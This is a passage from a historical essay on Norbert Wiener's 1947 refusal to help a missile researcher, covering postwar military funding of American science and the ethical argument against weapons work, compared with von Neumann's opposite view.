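# Norbert Wiener's refusal of military research funding and what it did to cybernetics

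## Wiener, cybernetics and the new military money for science

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who spent most of his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In January 1947 he published a letter refusing to send a report on his wartime work to a guided-missile researcher, and he largely avoided military research afterwards. At the time, the American armed services were becoming major funders of university science. Later writers have often blamed Wiener's refusal for the decline of cybernetics in the United States, but that claim needs testing.

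Wiener entered Tufts College at eleven, finished a degree in mathematics at fourteen and took a Harvard doctorate at eighteen with a dissertation on mathematical logic. He then went to Europe to study with Bertrand Russell and David Hilbert, among others. During the First World War he tried to become an officer and failed, worked on ballistics at the army's Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, and joined the army as an ordinary soldier shortly before the fighting stopped. He came to MIT around 1920 and made his name there with work on Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid, and on harmonic analysis, which breaks a complicated signal into simple waves. This work gave him tools for describing things that fluctuate irregularly over time, such as electrical noise and, later, the path of an aeroplane.

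Wiener was not a pacifist in those years. In September 1940, at the height of the German air raids on Britain, he wrote to Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of American war research, and volunteered, according to *The Ontology of the Enemy*, an interview with the historian of science Peter Galison (Najafi and Galison, 2003). In Wiener's papers, Mindell (1996, *Datum for its Own Annihilation*) found suggestions from the early 1940s that include anti-aircraft shells filled with flammable gas and ways to set fire to forests and grain crops from the air.

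### The anti-aircraft predictor

A shell took up to twenty seconds to reach a high-flying bomber, so gunners had to aim where the aircraft was going to be. The aiming devices of the time calculated this position as if it would fly straight. Wiener proposed to record the aircraft's recent track and use statistics to compute its most likely position when the shell arrived. The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), a civilian body that President Roosevelt had established in June 1940 to bring scientists into weapons work, paid for the project. Its section for fire control, meaning the aiming of guns, gave Wiener a contract on 1 December 1940, and he hired a young engineer, Julian Bigelow, to help build the apparatus. A second contract, for $2,000, paid Wiener to write up the theory. The NDRC issued the resulting report, which the missile researcher later asked for, to a restricted circle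 of readers in February 1942. Engineers nicknamed it the "Yellow Peril" after its yellow cover and difficult mathematics. Mindell puts the combined cost of the two contracts at just over $30,000, less than a third of one per cent of what the fire-control group spent during the war.

The predictor never became a working weapon. It made a strong impression at a demonstration in July 1942, but Warren Weaver, the mathematician who ran the fire-control section, wondered whether he had seen a useful miracle or a useless one. Wiener then used two recorded test flights to count how many shells would have burst within 40 yards of the aircraft. His final reports to Weaver, which the NDRC circulated together as *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* (1942), give 72 hits for the statistical method and 77 for a far simpler rule adapted from Hendrik Bode of Bell Telephone Laboratories. That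 rule extended the line from the aircraft's position ten seconds earlier through its present one. Wiener put most of the blame on the pilot, who had twenty seconds to change course, and told Weaver that any great improvement was "too distant to be significant in the present war". He still urged the armed forces to take up the study in their long-term programme.

The NDRC ended the project in January 1943. According to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, a history of wartime mathematics, it did so because Weaver's group did not find the work practical enough. Mindell is not quite satisfied with this explanation, since the sums were so small and Weaver thought so highly of the theory. He wonders whether the committee distrusted Wiener as a left-leaning Jewish professor who disdained secrecy, though he grants that no surviving document confirms it. Wiener's own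 hit counts seem to explain most of the decision.

### What Wiener meant by cybernetics

Wiener's work on the predictor gave him an idea that applied well beyond gunnery. To predict an aircraft's path, he had treated the pilot and the machine as one system, and he came to treat the gunner on the ground in the same way. In 1948 he named the wider subject cybernetics, from the Greek word for a steersman. MIT Libraries' *Year 88* (2011) reproduces his definition: "control and communication theory, whether in the machine or in the animal".

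The central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the result of its own action and uses the measurement to correct the next one. A thermostat registers that a room is two degrees too cold and switches the furnace on, then switches it off when the room reaches the set temperature. In Galison's illustration, a person walking towards a narrow doorway sees that he is drifting left, steps a little to the right, and keeps looking and correcting until he is through. The same terms (a goal, a measured error, a correction that shrinks the error) describe both cases, whether the parts are metal or muscle. Wiener's claim to cover machines and organisms with one theory rests on this shared description.

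Engineers had used feedback of this kind for a long time, in thermostats and in the governors that kept steam engines at a steady speed. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the founding move of cybernetics was to generalize this picture as widely as possible. Wiener, Bigelow and the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth did this in a short 1943 paper, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", which defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that an observer may interpret as directed to a goal. Wiener's 1948 book added information, meaning the messages that carry the measurement and the correction, along with digital computing, psychology and psychiatry.

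In 1950 Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, objected that the 1943 definition of purpose ruled nothing out. If a clock ran for years and broke down at midnight on New Year's Eve, he argued, the definition would allow us to call that its purpose. Wiener and a colleague replied that a loaded roulette wheel was purposeful, but only passively, whereas a guided missile or a predictor acts to correct itself. Their reply distinguishes between kinds of machine but leaves open whether human intention is anything more than self-correction. On that question, Wiener simply held that humans, as objects of science, do not differ from machines.

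Others had the same idea as Wiener. Harold Hazen, an MIT engineer on the fire-control committee, wrote to Weaver in May 1941 that they ought to study the human being as a servo, or self-correcting component, in the aiming system. By the time Wiener toured military sites in late 1942, the committee was already paying psychologists at several universities to do this. Mindell therefore treats Wiener's synthesis as an inspired statement of a pattern already spreading among engineers, and he criticizes Wiener for hardly ever citing the engineers who had published on feedback before him.

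Wiener differed from the others partly because he was free to talk. He had resigned as a consultant to MIT's Radiation Laboratory, the wartime centre for radar, in February 1942, and once the NDRC dropped his project he had no war contracts and no restrictions on new publications. The others had to keep their work secret until at least 1945. The military had funded the work from which cybernetics grew, but Wiener was able to present the subject as a civilian science partly because his own military funding had ended.

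The new science found readers quickly. By 1961, when the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1948) came out, Wiener worried that ideas that had once seemed "novel and perhaps even shocking" would now strike people as commonplace.

### Who paid for American science

Before 1940 the armed services had little to do with university research, and the rest of the federal government did not do much more, except to support agricultural research at the land-grant colleges. Universities paid for science with their own funds and money from philanthropic foundations, and large companies such as American Telephone and Telegraph and General Electric ran their own laboratories. The services were not pressing for a larger role. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Military's Role in Stimulating Science and Technology* retells a story from the First World War in which the American Chemical Society offered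 its help and the secretary of war answered that his department already had a chemist. When endowments shrank in the Depression of the 1930s, neither the New Deal nor the services made up the loss.

The war changed both the scale of scientific research and who paid for it. Bush's organization, which grew from the NDRC into the Office of Scientific Research and Development, mostly left scientists in civilian laboratories and paid their institutions to do the work. It had recruited some 6,000 physicists, chemists, mathematicians and engineers by mid-1941 and 30,000 by the end of the war. Stever (2002), a physicist who worked in weapons research during those years, reports in his memoir *In War and Peace* that federal spending on research and development rose from $280 million in 1943 to $1.59 billion in 1945. *The Postwar Organization of Science*, a chapter in the history of the National Academy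 of Sciences, calls the arrangement unprecedented in its centralization, scale and autonomy.

Bush's office was to close when the war ended, and officials began to worry early about what would follow. In September 1944 a committee of officers and civilians advised the secretaries of war and the navy to find a way of "keeping the country's outstanding scientists interested in military research". Within a few months the National Academy, a private body, set up a research board for this purpose. The president's budget director, Harold Smith, objected that the government could not hold such a board to account, and on 31 March 1945 Roosevelt forbade the services to transfer any money to it. Bush proposed a different plan, an independent federal foundation that would support all the sciences, including military research. Congress did not create the National Science Foundation until 1950.

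That left a gap of about five years, and the Navy filled much of it. Piore (1948), who headed the physical sciences division of the Navy's programme, explained in *Investment in basic research* that the programme began in the autumn of 1945, when scientists were going home and needed funds to resume ordinary research. Congress gave it a legal basis with *Public Law 588* (1946), which created the Office of Naval Research (ONR) on 1 August 1946. The ONR's *Records Overview for Researchers* describes the office as the government's first permanent military agency for funding civilian research in peacetime. A naval officer headed the office, but civilian scientists ran the programme, and they often paid for work with no direct use to a navy.

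By November 1948, on Piore's count, the ONR was supporting basic research at about 150 colleges and nonprofit institutions in 36 states, Alaska and the District of Columbia. Some physicists already depended heavily on military money in 1946. That October, Philip Morrison, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, told a *New York Herald Tribune* forum that the armed services had paid for all or part of the work behind half the papers at the latest Berkeley meeting of the American Physical Society, and that some schools got ninety per cent of their research support from the Navy. Morrison was warning against the trend, and he was describing one meeting and a few unnamed schools, so his figures cannot be treated as national averages.

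The services kept funding science even as defence spending fell from $81.5 billion in 1945 to $13.1 billion in 1947. The Army Air Force cancelled half of its 28 missile programmes in 1947. Wiener could see the new arrangement at his own university, MIT, which was negotiating a guided-missile programme with the Navy in late 1945. Stever became the programme's executive officer that December. Julius Stratton, who recruited him, was also the first head of the Research Laboratory of Electronics, which MIT formed in 1946 from parts of the wartime radar laboratory.

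Defence patronage here means payment for research by armed services or defence agencies, whether or not the research concerns weapons. A patron is any body that pays for research and can influence or end it by choosing what to pay for. The patron's influence depends a good deal on the form of the payment.

Foundations usually gave grants, which supported a person or project for a stated purpose without buying anything. Under a contract, the payer buys a piece of work and can change the terms or end the arrangement, and the university owes something in return, if only reports. Bush's office had adapted the contract to research, where nobody can promise a result. It described the goal loosely, covered the university's costs without profit or loss, and amended the terms as the war went on. Bush also insisted on keeping research separate from the purchase of finished weapons, because officers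 who buy to a standard and a schedule have little patience with work that might fail.

The ONR continued to fund research through contracts, on generous terms. *Research in human relations and training*, a 1950 account of its programme, describes them as leaving the scientist free to "initiate, explore, teach, and publish". The account is friendly to the office, but the range of work the office paid for supports it. The Navy could still let a contract lapse if it lost interest, much as the NDRC had dropped Wiener's.

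Military funding and classification are separate matters. When officials classify research, the law restricts who may read it or learn its results, and a scientist who passes it to an unauthorized person commits a crime. Defence money could pay for open research, as most of the ONR's university work was meant to be, or for research that the author's own colleagues could not see. Wiener had done classified work. His final report of December 1942 is marked "Confidential" and carries a warning under the Espionage Act. The NDRC numbered the 64 copies of the first distribution and listed who was to get each, and Wiener himself received number 48. MIT's press published the theory from the "Yellow Peril" as an ordinary book in 1949, but the authority for declassifying the final report dates from August 1960.

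## What Wiener refused and what he did not

Writers use the phrase "Wiener's refusal" for several different acts. Around the end of 1946 he withheld a wartime paper from a missile researcher, declared in print that he did not expect to publish work that militarists could misuse, declined a computing post in California, and withdrew from a Harvard meeting that the Navy was helping to sponsor. Many later accounts add that he turned down military money, the only one of these acts he did not describe himself. That omission matters for any claim that his refusal deprived cybernetics of funding.

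### Before the letter

Wiener had a chance to refuse work on the atomic bomb but never did so outright. In his autobiography, *I Am a Mathematician* (1956), he recalls that Vannevar Bush called him to Washington during the war and told him that Harold Urey, a chemist at Columbia University, wanted help with a problem in separating uranium isotopes. Wiener was busy with the anti-aircraft predictor and thought he had no particular talent for Urey's problem. He showed little enthusiasm but did not say no, and he heard nothing more. He was later very glad to have had no share in the bomb, but he admits that until then the moral problem of warfare "had not concerned me directly".

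The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 led Wiener to write a letter of resignation to the president of MIT that autumn. According to Ronald Kline's encyclopedia entry *Wiener, Norbert*, he meant to leave science altogether because he thought scientists had become the armourers of the military and had no control over their own research. Kline, a historian of engineering at Cornell, adds that Wiener may never have sent the letter. Wiener stayed at MIT until he died in 1964, but Kline reports that he stopped doing military work.

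This break was less abrupt than some writers suggest. The physicist Freeman Dyson, reviewing a biography of Wiener in The New York Review of Books, says that Wiener decided at the time of the bombings to have "nothing to do either with government or with industry". But Wiener later agreed to give a paper at the symposium that Harvard and the Navy were organizing for January 1947, and he seems to have seen no difficulty in it until about two weeks beforehand. If he had adopted a rule against military sponsors in 1945, he was not yet applying it.

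### The letter in the *Atlantic Monthly*

In *A Scientist Rebels*, published in the magazine's January 1947 issue, Wiener (1947) answered a man who was working on "controlled missiles" and wanted a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the NDRC. Wiener first told him that the paper belonged to a government organization and that he was free to ask for it there. If it was out of print, Wiener added, the government could surely find a way to supply it.

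Wiener then explained that he would not supply the paper himself because Hiroshima had convinced him that handing over scientific information could have grave consequences, and he did not want to help bomb defenceless people. He conceded that the researcher could get hold of the material with enough effort, so "I can only protest pro forma". He was even pleased that the paper was hard to find, since this gave him a chance to raise the moral issue.

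By Wiener's own account, the missile project lost very little, since it could request the report from Washington instead of from him. But it did lose his help. He refused to give "any information concerning my past work", which covers explanations and advice as well as the report. Engineers had found the report's mathematics hard enough to joke about, so talking to Wiener might have helped the project more than another copy would.

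Wiener presented the decision as his own and did not use the secrecy rules as an excuse, although the report's readership had originally been restricted. He admitted that he was censoring his own ideas and that this might sound arbitrary, but he would not accept "a censorship in which I do not participate".

Near the end, Wiener wrote, "I do not expect to publish any future work of mine" that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". Triclot (2006), in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*, calls this a heavy commitment and says Wiener swore to it, but the wording is looser than an oath. Wiener said what he expected to do, limited it to future work, and left himself to judge which results were dangerous and which militarists were irresponsible. Under those terms, he could and did publish a great deal without breaking his undertaking.

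Wiener closed the letter by saying he was sending it to other scientists so that they could make "their own independent decisions" if the same thing happened to them, but he did not ask them to follow his example.

Wiener's letter did not discuss grants, contracts or who should pay for research. The magazine's editor did not raise the subject either, and introduced the letter as a protest against a request to join in "indiscriminate rearmament" less than two years after victory. Some readers did connect the letter to that subject. Fenwick (1947), a Trotskyist writer, argued in March that the military had almost completely usurped free scientific investigation, and that sensitive scientists like Wiener were beginning to notice. This was a reasonable reading, since Wiener did complain about military restrictions on scientists, but Fenwick extended that complaint to control of research as a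 whole.

### Who asked, and when

Accounts differ on who asked for the paper. The *Atlantic*'s editor described him as a research scientist at "a great aircraft corporation", and Triclot identifies him as an engineer at Boeing. In his autobiography, Wiener calls him only a colleague who wanted the information for military purposes. Herman Wolk, a historian at Strategic Air Command headquarters, wrote in *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1962) that Wiener had refused a request from the Air Force in 1946.

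All of these descriptions except Wolk's fit one person. Wolk's is probably shorthand for a company with an Air Force missile project, since the Air Force did not become a separate service until September 1947. The editor's version is more reliable because the magazine printed it alongside the letter. In that version, Wiener turned away an employee of a private firm, and he had received no order or request from a military officer.

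Wiener's autobiography also gets the order of events wrong. He places the request in a "complex of events" that began in the autumn of 1944, then describes the letter, the California post and the Harvard symposium before he turns to Hiroshima. He says these earlier emotions were nothing compared with what he felt at the bombing. But he had cited Hiroshima and Nagasaki in the letter, and the symposium took place seventeen months after the bombs fell.

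He also remembered the request differently. In the autobiography, the colleague asks about Wiener's "newer work", and Wiener hesitates partly because he has been worrying about automatic factories and mass unemployment. In the letter, the researcher asks for an old wartime paper, and Wiener does not mention factories. Wiener dictated the book and signed its preface in February 1955, eight years after the letter appeared. Most likely, he had begun to worry about automation in 1944 and later combined the two episodes in his memory. The printed letter is the better source for the request and Wiener's answer. The autobiography is the main source for what happened next, so some of the details below may also be misremembered.

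### The California post

The idea of publishing the letter came from a colleague with "a flair for journalism", who told Wiener to send it to the *Atlantic* after Wiener showed it to him. Wiener later reflected that publishing it had bound him, but not the colleague, to a deep moral commitment, and that he might have hesitated if he had thought it through.

The commitment soon affected Wiener's possible role in a California computing project. Another acquaintance, who had taught at MIT before returning to the University of California, had been recommending him to lead or advise it. He had not asked Wiener first because he assumed nobody would turn down California. The project was to come under the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency within the Department of Commerce, but Wiener called it "semimilitary" because he expected that for years to come the armed services would take over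 whatever it built.

There were good grounds for this suspicion. J. H. Curtiss of the Bureau compiled a list of the government's computer projects, which a mathematical journal printed with its account of the Harvard meeting, *A Symposium of Large Scale Digital Calculating Machinery* (1947). Two of the three Bureau projects on the list had military backing. The Army's Ordnance Department was supporting work on components, and the ONR was supporting the construction of a machine. The Bureau of the Census was supporting the construction of another machine. Curtiss did not include the California project, so his list does not show who would have paid for it.

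Wiener declined. He disliked both the purpose of the work and its conditions, which would have included secrecy, a police examination of his opinions and a load of administration. He thought these conditions would have broken him within a few months. With the *Atlantic* letter in mind, he felt he had no alternative, but he immediately added that he would probably have declined anyway because he "did not fancy [himself] as an administrator".

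Losing the California post is poor evidence of what Wiener was willing to give up for his principles, because he admitted that he did not want the job and thought he would be bad at it. The episode matters mainly for what it led him to do about Harvard.

### The Harvard symposium

Wiener had promised a paper for a symposium on large calculating machines that Howard Aiken, the director of Harvard's Computation Laboratory, had organized for 7–10 January 1947. Harvard and the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance jointly sponsored it. The meeting celebrated the opening of the laboratory's new building and gave the 336 participants a preview of the Mark II, a calculator that Harvard was assembling for the Navy's proving ground at Dahlgren, Virginia.

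About two weeks before the symposium opened, around Christmas 1946, Wiener asked Aiken to let him withdraw. He explained that the California offer had forced him to take a definite stand, and that he could not "accept one sort of a military association and reject another". He had already turned down the military connection in that offer, and the speaking engagement was with the Navy.

Wiener came away believing that Aiken had time to remove his name from the programme. Aiken crossed it out on the printed copies that went to participants and the press. Reporters asked Wiener whether this had anything to do with his letter in the *Atlantic*, and he told them that it had and that Aiken had consented. When the reporters then went to Aiken, he decided that Wiener had plotted to discredit him and turn the meeting into a scandal. Wiener insisted that he had expected no publicity.

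This is Wiener's side of the quarrel, but other details fit it. The journal's account of the meeting lists the people who registered, including journalists from *Time*, *Newsweek*, the *New York Herald Tribune*, the *Christian Science Monitor* and the *Boston Post*, but not Wiener. He is also missing from the published programme. It does list Louis Couffignal, whose paper nobody read at the meeting, so failing to speak was not enough to take a person off it. On the morning after the opening, the student newspaper, the *Harvard Crimson*, ran a friendly story, *Symposium of Calculator Experts Opens New Computator Laboratory*, which mentioned two speakers absent through illness but not Wiener, so any scandal had not reached the paper by then.

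It reached the national press, according to Strand's *The 'Rebellious Scientist' Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*. Strand mistakenly places the symposium at MIT, an easy error because Wiener was a professor there and the meeting was in the same city.

Wiener's withdrawal from the meeting denied the Navy his name on its programme but did not keep any knowledge from the armed services. Aiken's laboratory planned to publish all the papers, and the press attended. Julian Bigelow, who had built the predictor with Wiener, was there, as were Harold Hazen of the old fire-control committee and Julius Stratton, who chaired a session. Samuel Caldwell of MIT was scheduled to speak on "Publication, classification, and patents" on the last afternoon.

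### Did Wiener turn down military money?

Many writers state that Wiener refused military funding, but they disagree about what his rule was. According to *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (Technology and Society, 2017), he avoided any government grant that came from the Department of Defense. According to the biographical archive MacTutor, he refused all government funding after the war. *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, mentions his "refusal of military funding" in passing while discussing the CIA's part in founding the American Society for Cybernetics. Dyson contrasts him with the mathematician John von Neumann, who was willing to take government money for research when Wiener was not.

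None of these statements identifies a specific grant, the office that offered it or the date. Technology and Society cites Kline, but for the consequences of Wiener's stance, such as the acclaim he missed by not working on military projects. Kline's own encyclopedia entry lists the information Wiener withheld, the symposium he refused to attend and the end of his military work, but it does not mention a declined grant. Dyson was reviewing a biography by Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, who had free access to the family's private papers, so his remark may be based on a letter, though he does not quote one.

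Wiener gave a chapter of his autobiography to the moral problems of a scientist. He discussed the paper, the post and the symposium there at some length, including the line through his name. He did not mention turning down any money, although a dramatic refusal of a Navy offer would have fitted the chapter very well.

That does not mean he took defence money. Someone who never applies for a grant leaves no letter refusing one, and a mathematician on a professor's salary can manage without grants more easily than a physicist with a laboratory to equip. Wiener plainly objected to the armed services as patrons. In August 1947 he published an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* whose title, cited by Triclot, calls them unfit "almoners" (people who hand out charity on someone else's behalf) for education and science. The article appeared seven months after the *Atlantic* letter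 and is far better evidence on the question of money than the letter.

Wiener probably made a practice of not seeking military funds and rarely, if ever, had any to send back. Broader accounts of his refusal overstate it. He did not cut himself off from industry, for instance. He spoke about the automatic factory to a society of managers in the winter of 1949 and spoke to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in December 1952, and he was pleased when an executive of Remington Rand, an office-machine company, backed him up.

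### Where he drew the line

Some of what Wiener did in these years is hard to reconcile with a simple rule against helping the military. At about the time he refused the missile researcher, he spoke at a meeting for Princeton's bicentennial on prediction theory, the subject of the paper he had just withheld. He knew that the material "could ultimately be used for military purposes", and he says he relied on the abstractness of his talk and the "natural inertia" of his colleagues to prevent any immediate use.

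The two cases do differ, because at Princeton he was explaining general theory to mathematicians, while the man from the aircraft company had told him he was building a missile. Still, trusting an audience to be slow is a weak safeguard, especially with applied mathematicians, many of whom had worked on weapons in the recent war.

The 1949 book version of the wartime report raises the same difficulty more sharply. A bibliography in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) gives its full title as *Extrapolation, Interpolation and Smoothing of Stationary Time Series, with Engineering Applications*. Two years after the letter, the researcher could have bought Wiener's theory as a book. Its publication did not strictly break the promise in the *Atlantic*, which covered only future work, but it ended any inconvenience that withholding the paper might have caused the missile project.

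By then Wiener had changed his mind about secrecy. He writes that he considered suppressing his ideas for some time but gave it up as impossible, because other people were bound to arrive at them. "I could not get off the back of this bronco," he says, so he decided to publicize his ideas as widely as possible and warn everybody about the dangers. He went first to trade unionists, who were friendly but would not pass his warnings on to their members. He later had better luck with Walter Reuther of the United Automobile Workers.

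Wiener kept the rest of his position. In November 1948 he published a second essay in the *Bulletin*, "A Rebellious Scientist After Two Years", which Strand quotes. He still saw no reason to give his results to anyone, whether an army officer or "the kept scientist of a great corporation", if he thought they would not serve science and humanity. Together, the book and the essay amount to a workable rule, under which he would publish his theories for everyone, including soldiers, but would not do the military any personal favours. This rule is much narrower than his sentence in the *Atlantic* about publication suggests.

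Wiener's employer is the hardest case. Curtiss's list shows that MIT's Servomechanisms Laboratory was building a digital computer for the ONR, to form part of "a large guided-missile flight simulator". His own university was therefore doing the kind of missile research that he would not assist by post. He had thought of leaving in 1945, but he stayed, and he dedicated the autobiography to MIT for giving him "the freedom to think". He accepted a career at MIT but not four days under the Navy's sponsorship at Harvard, probably because MIT did not make him work on its contracts or lend his name to them, whereas a speaker at Aiken's symposium would have appeared on the Navy's programme. Wiener objected to taking part himself, and he did not extend that objection to every institution that took the money.

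It is similarly unclear whether military money supported his papers of the 1950s. A university contract can pay for an assistant, equipment or a co-author's time, and authors usually thank the sponsor in a note. A note thanking a military sponsor in one of Wiener's papers would show that defence money had supported work he signed, though not that he had asked for it. Checking these acknowledgements would test the claim that he refused military funds much better than relying on his biographers' general statements.

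The refusal may have most clearly affected what he chose to work on. In *Cybernetics* (1948), as Kline quotes it, he recommended keeping to fields such as physiology and psychology, "most remote from war and exploitation". Triclot argues that he left computing because military agencies paid for most of it, and took up the design of artificial limbs instead. There were few alternatives. In the journal's account of the Harvard symposium, its editors could name only two American groups planning digital machines without federal help, Eastman Kodak and the University of California at Berkeley.

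According to his autobiography, Wiener spent these years analysing brain waves with Arturo Rosenblueth and studying leukaemia with a colleague named Paul Hahn, treating the disease as a fault in the feedback that regulates white blood cells. This work was remote from missiles, but Wiener had been working with Rosenblueth on purpose and feedback since before their 1943 paper, when he was still under contract to the fire-control committee, so he might well have ended up in physiology without any quarrel with the military.

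## The argument against helping to build weapons

Wiener's letter to the missile researcher contains a general argument as well as a personal refusal. He did not number its steps or state all of them, but they run roughly as follows:

1. Giving someone scientific information can have grave consequences, so it is not automatically innocent.
2. If scientists spread information about a weapon, somebody will almost certainly use that weapon.
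3. Guided missiles can only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and they protect nobody at home.
4. Scientists share responsibility for the uses of their work that they can foresee.
5. Scientists must therefore choose whom to tell.

Wiener's conclusion went against a custom he called the comity of scholars, under which a scientist helped anyone who asked in earnest. The conclusion does not need the absolute claims he based it on, some of which are wrong. If a missile would probably kill many civilians and protect few, a scientist would have good reason to think before answering a request for help with it.

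After Hiroshima, few people would have denied that information can have grave consequences. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, called Wiener's refusal honourable but asked whether suppressing some scientific information meant suppressing all of it, since nobody can tell what will turn out to have a military use. Wiener's own theory is a good example. He used the statistics he had developed for the anti-aircraft predictor to analyse brain waves, and he considered this his most significant work in physiology.

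Still, the missile researcher had told Wiener what he was working on, so Wiener could judge that request without foreseeing every use of the theory. Fenwick's objection is stronger against Wiener's statement that he did not expect to publish dangerous work, because an author cannot know what all the readers of a journal are planning.

### Would somebody use the weapon?

Wiener's evidence for the second premise was the atomic bomb. In his autobiography, he said he thought officials had been so ready to drop it partly because they had spent billions of dollars and would have to justify this to Congress, which would be much easier if the bomb had helped to end the war. He also thought the time between the test and Hiroshima was too short for clear thinking, and officials rejected a proposal to show the Japanese authorities a demonstration in the South Pacific. He suspected that some of the people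 involved simply wanted "to see the wheels go round".

These pressures were strongest in 1945, when the United States was at war with a country that had no atomic bomb to use in reply. Several more countries have built nuclear weapons since then, but none has used one in war since Nagasaki. Guided missiles, however, have been used in many wars, and Germany had already fired thousands of them at London and Antwerp before Wiener wrote his letter. Wiener was therefore right about missiles with ordinary explosives, but so far wrong about the combination he feared most, a missile carrying an atomic bomb.

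### Can a missile protect anyone?

Wiener seems to have been thinking of long-range missiles aimed at cities, and it was reasonable at the time to say that these killed indiscriminately. Scientific American's *Wanted* (1945) reported a forecast by General Henry Arnold, head of the Army Air Forces, that better controls could one day allow exact hits on targets "of a mile square or less" anywhere in the world. The forecast was optimistic, and even a square mile of a city holds many civilians. Guidance later became good enough to hit a single building, so progress in control engineering, Wiener's own subject, made his description less accurate.

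The full title of the same item called for a weapon to intercept atomic bombs. A guided missile was an obvious candidate, and one that shoots down a bomber on its way to a city protects civilians. If Triclot is right that the researcher whose request Wiener refused worked at Boeing, the researcher was probably helping to design such a missile, because the company's missile project in 1946, the Ground-to-Air Pilotless Aircraft, was intended to shoot down bombers.

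Boeing later developed another anti-aircraft missile, Bomarc. *Bomarc Meeting with AFCRC WADC and Boeing* (Cubitt, 1953) lists its ground equipment, which included stations to track the target, stations to track the missile, a computer to work out the missile's course and links to send data up to it. Wiener had worked on the same problem during the war, except that Bomarc's operators could correct the missile's course after firing it. Wiener did not ask whether the researcher's project was defensive, and he may not have known that it was.

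Defence against atomic weapons was admittedly much harder than defence against ordinary bombing. If interceptors stop nine bombers out of ten, the tenth can still destroy a city. The physicist Louis Ridenour, who answered Wiener in the *Atlantic* in 1947, had himself written a chapter on atomic weapons called "There Is No Defense" the year before.

A missile can also protect a country through deterrence, where an enemy holds off attacking because it expects retaliation. Wiener ruled this out in the letter, writing that possessing missiles could "do nothing but endanger us". But in his autobiography he said Hiroshima had shown every other country that its survival and independence depended on quickly getting a similar weapon. He meant this as a warning about an arms race, but it is also most of the case for deterrence, since a country's independence could hardly depend on a weapon that gave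 it no protection.

Deterrence could still fail through an accident or a misjudgement, and one failure might kill more people than any earlier war. Wiener's argument would have been stronger if he had said that missiles offer some protection but carry a small chance of an enormous catastrophe. Reasonable people can disagree about whether the protection justifies the risk, but Wiener did not allow for such disagreement in the letter.

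Fenwick challenged the third premise on different grounds. He asked how anyone could object to killing civilians with missiles while condoning the same slaughter by area bombing, and why it was moral to kill a conscripted civilian but not his neighbour. Wiener had not condoned area bombing, and he later agreed that the kind of bomb made little difference to the people it killed.

Wiener treated the new weapons differently for a political reason. No government could fight the earlier great wars without the prolonged effort of millions of people, but atomic weapons allowed a few thousand people to threaten millions with little immediate risk to themselves. This argument is better than the one in the letter because it holds even if the missiles are accurate and usually deter.

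### Responsibility and Wiener's own war work

Links' *The socialism of Norbert Wiener* describes Wiener as unusual among technologists because he turned his horror at Hiroshima into a general theory of individual responsibility. His own record is awkward for that theory because he had volunteered for war work, proposed burning forests and grain crops, and developed the predictor.

The predictor is fairly easy to defend, since its foreseeable use was against bombers when bombers were burning British cities. The incendiary proposals are harder to defend, because burning grain deprives civilians of food. Wiener did not pretend that he had always held his later views, and changing his mind does not make those views wrong. His war work does show, however, that he once thought a scientist should help to build weapons against a bad enough enemy.

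The main change by 1947 was in Wiener's opinion of the people who would control the weapons. In the letter he said the atomic scientists had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they were least inclined to trust. He later wrote that he wished he could accept the policy makers' wisdom and give up his own judgement, but had no reason to think their judgement on the larger questions was any better than his. He also believed he knew more foreign scientists than they did and could better predict how the rest of the world would react to the bomb.

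Wiener claimed only the right to withhold his own help. The government could still build its missiles and send the researcher the paper, which answers the objection that voters had not chosen Wiener to decide American defence policy. He did not need to be wiser than the government to justify refusing.

Fenwick thought Wiener had a weak case for blaming the military at all, because scientists had brought nuclear fission to the armed forces' attention and pushed for the atomic programme. He named Albert Einstein, a former pacifist, as one of those who started the campaign. If Fenwick was right, the fourth premise is stronger, because scientists had campaigned for the programme as well as working on it.

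Individual responsibility is also a heavier burden for some scientists than for others. Wiener wrote in *Cybernetics*, as Links quotes it, that "wheedling, bribery, and intimidation" would induce a young scientist to work on missiles or the atomic bomb. A young scientist under that pressure is less free to refuse than a famous professor at MIT.

### Von Neumann's opposite conclusion

The mathematician John von Neumann knew Wiener well and shared many of his interests, but he drew the opposite conclusion about weapons. He helped design the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos and went on advising the armed services after the war. In the early 1950s he chaired the committee that urged the Air Force to speed up its intercontinental missile, and in 1955 he joined the Atomic Energy Commission. He told senators at his confirmation hearing that he was violently anti-communist and more militaristic than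 most people.

Von Neumann set out some of his reasoning in "Can We Survive Technology?", a 1955 essay for *Fortune*. He argued that the useful and harmful sides of a technology are too closely linked to separate, so trying to hold back the dangerous parts would not work. People would have to manage the dangers as they arose, with patience and judgement. On this view, Wiener was wrong to think a scientist could do much good by sorting safe information from dangerous information.

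The case for helping the military also starts from Wiener's premise that scientists are responsible for the foreseeable results of the help they give. They are presumably responsible for the foreseeable results of refusing it too. Someone who believed that the Soviet Union would build long-range missiles anyway, and that only American missiles could deter it from using them, would consider refusal the more dangerous choice. The physicist Edward Teller took a similar position in the late 1940s, arguing that if nations could not agree on international control of atomic energy, atomic scientists had a duty to keep their country prepared for war.

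Wiener could not easily dismiss this reasoning. He did not believe officials who promised a long American monopoly on the bomb, so he expected the Soviet Union to catch up. He had also acted on much the same reasoning in 1940.

The disagreement is mainly about what the American government would do with the weapons. Von Neumann's position is strong if the weapons stay unused and keep the peace. But *Life*'s obituary quoted him as having favoured bombing the Soviet Union immediately, before it could build up its own forces. Given that one of the ablest advisers to the missile programme talked like that, Wiener's fear that possessing the weapons would encourage recklessness does not look foolish. Soviet scientists could also use von Neumann's argument to justify their own missiles, and each side would then build more in response to the other.

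### Would others have done the work anyway?

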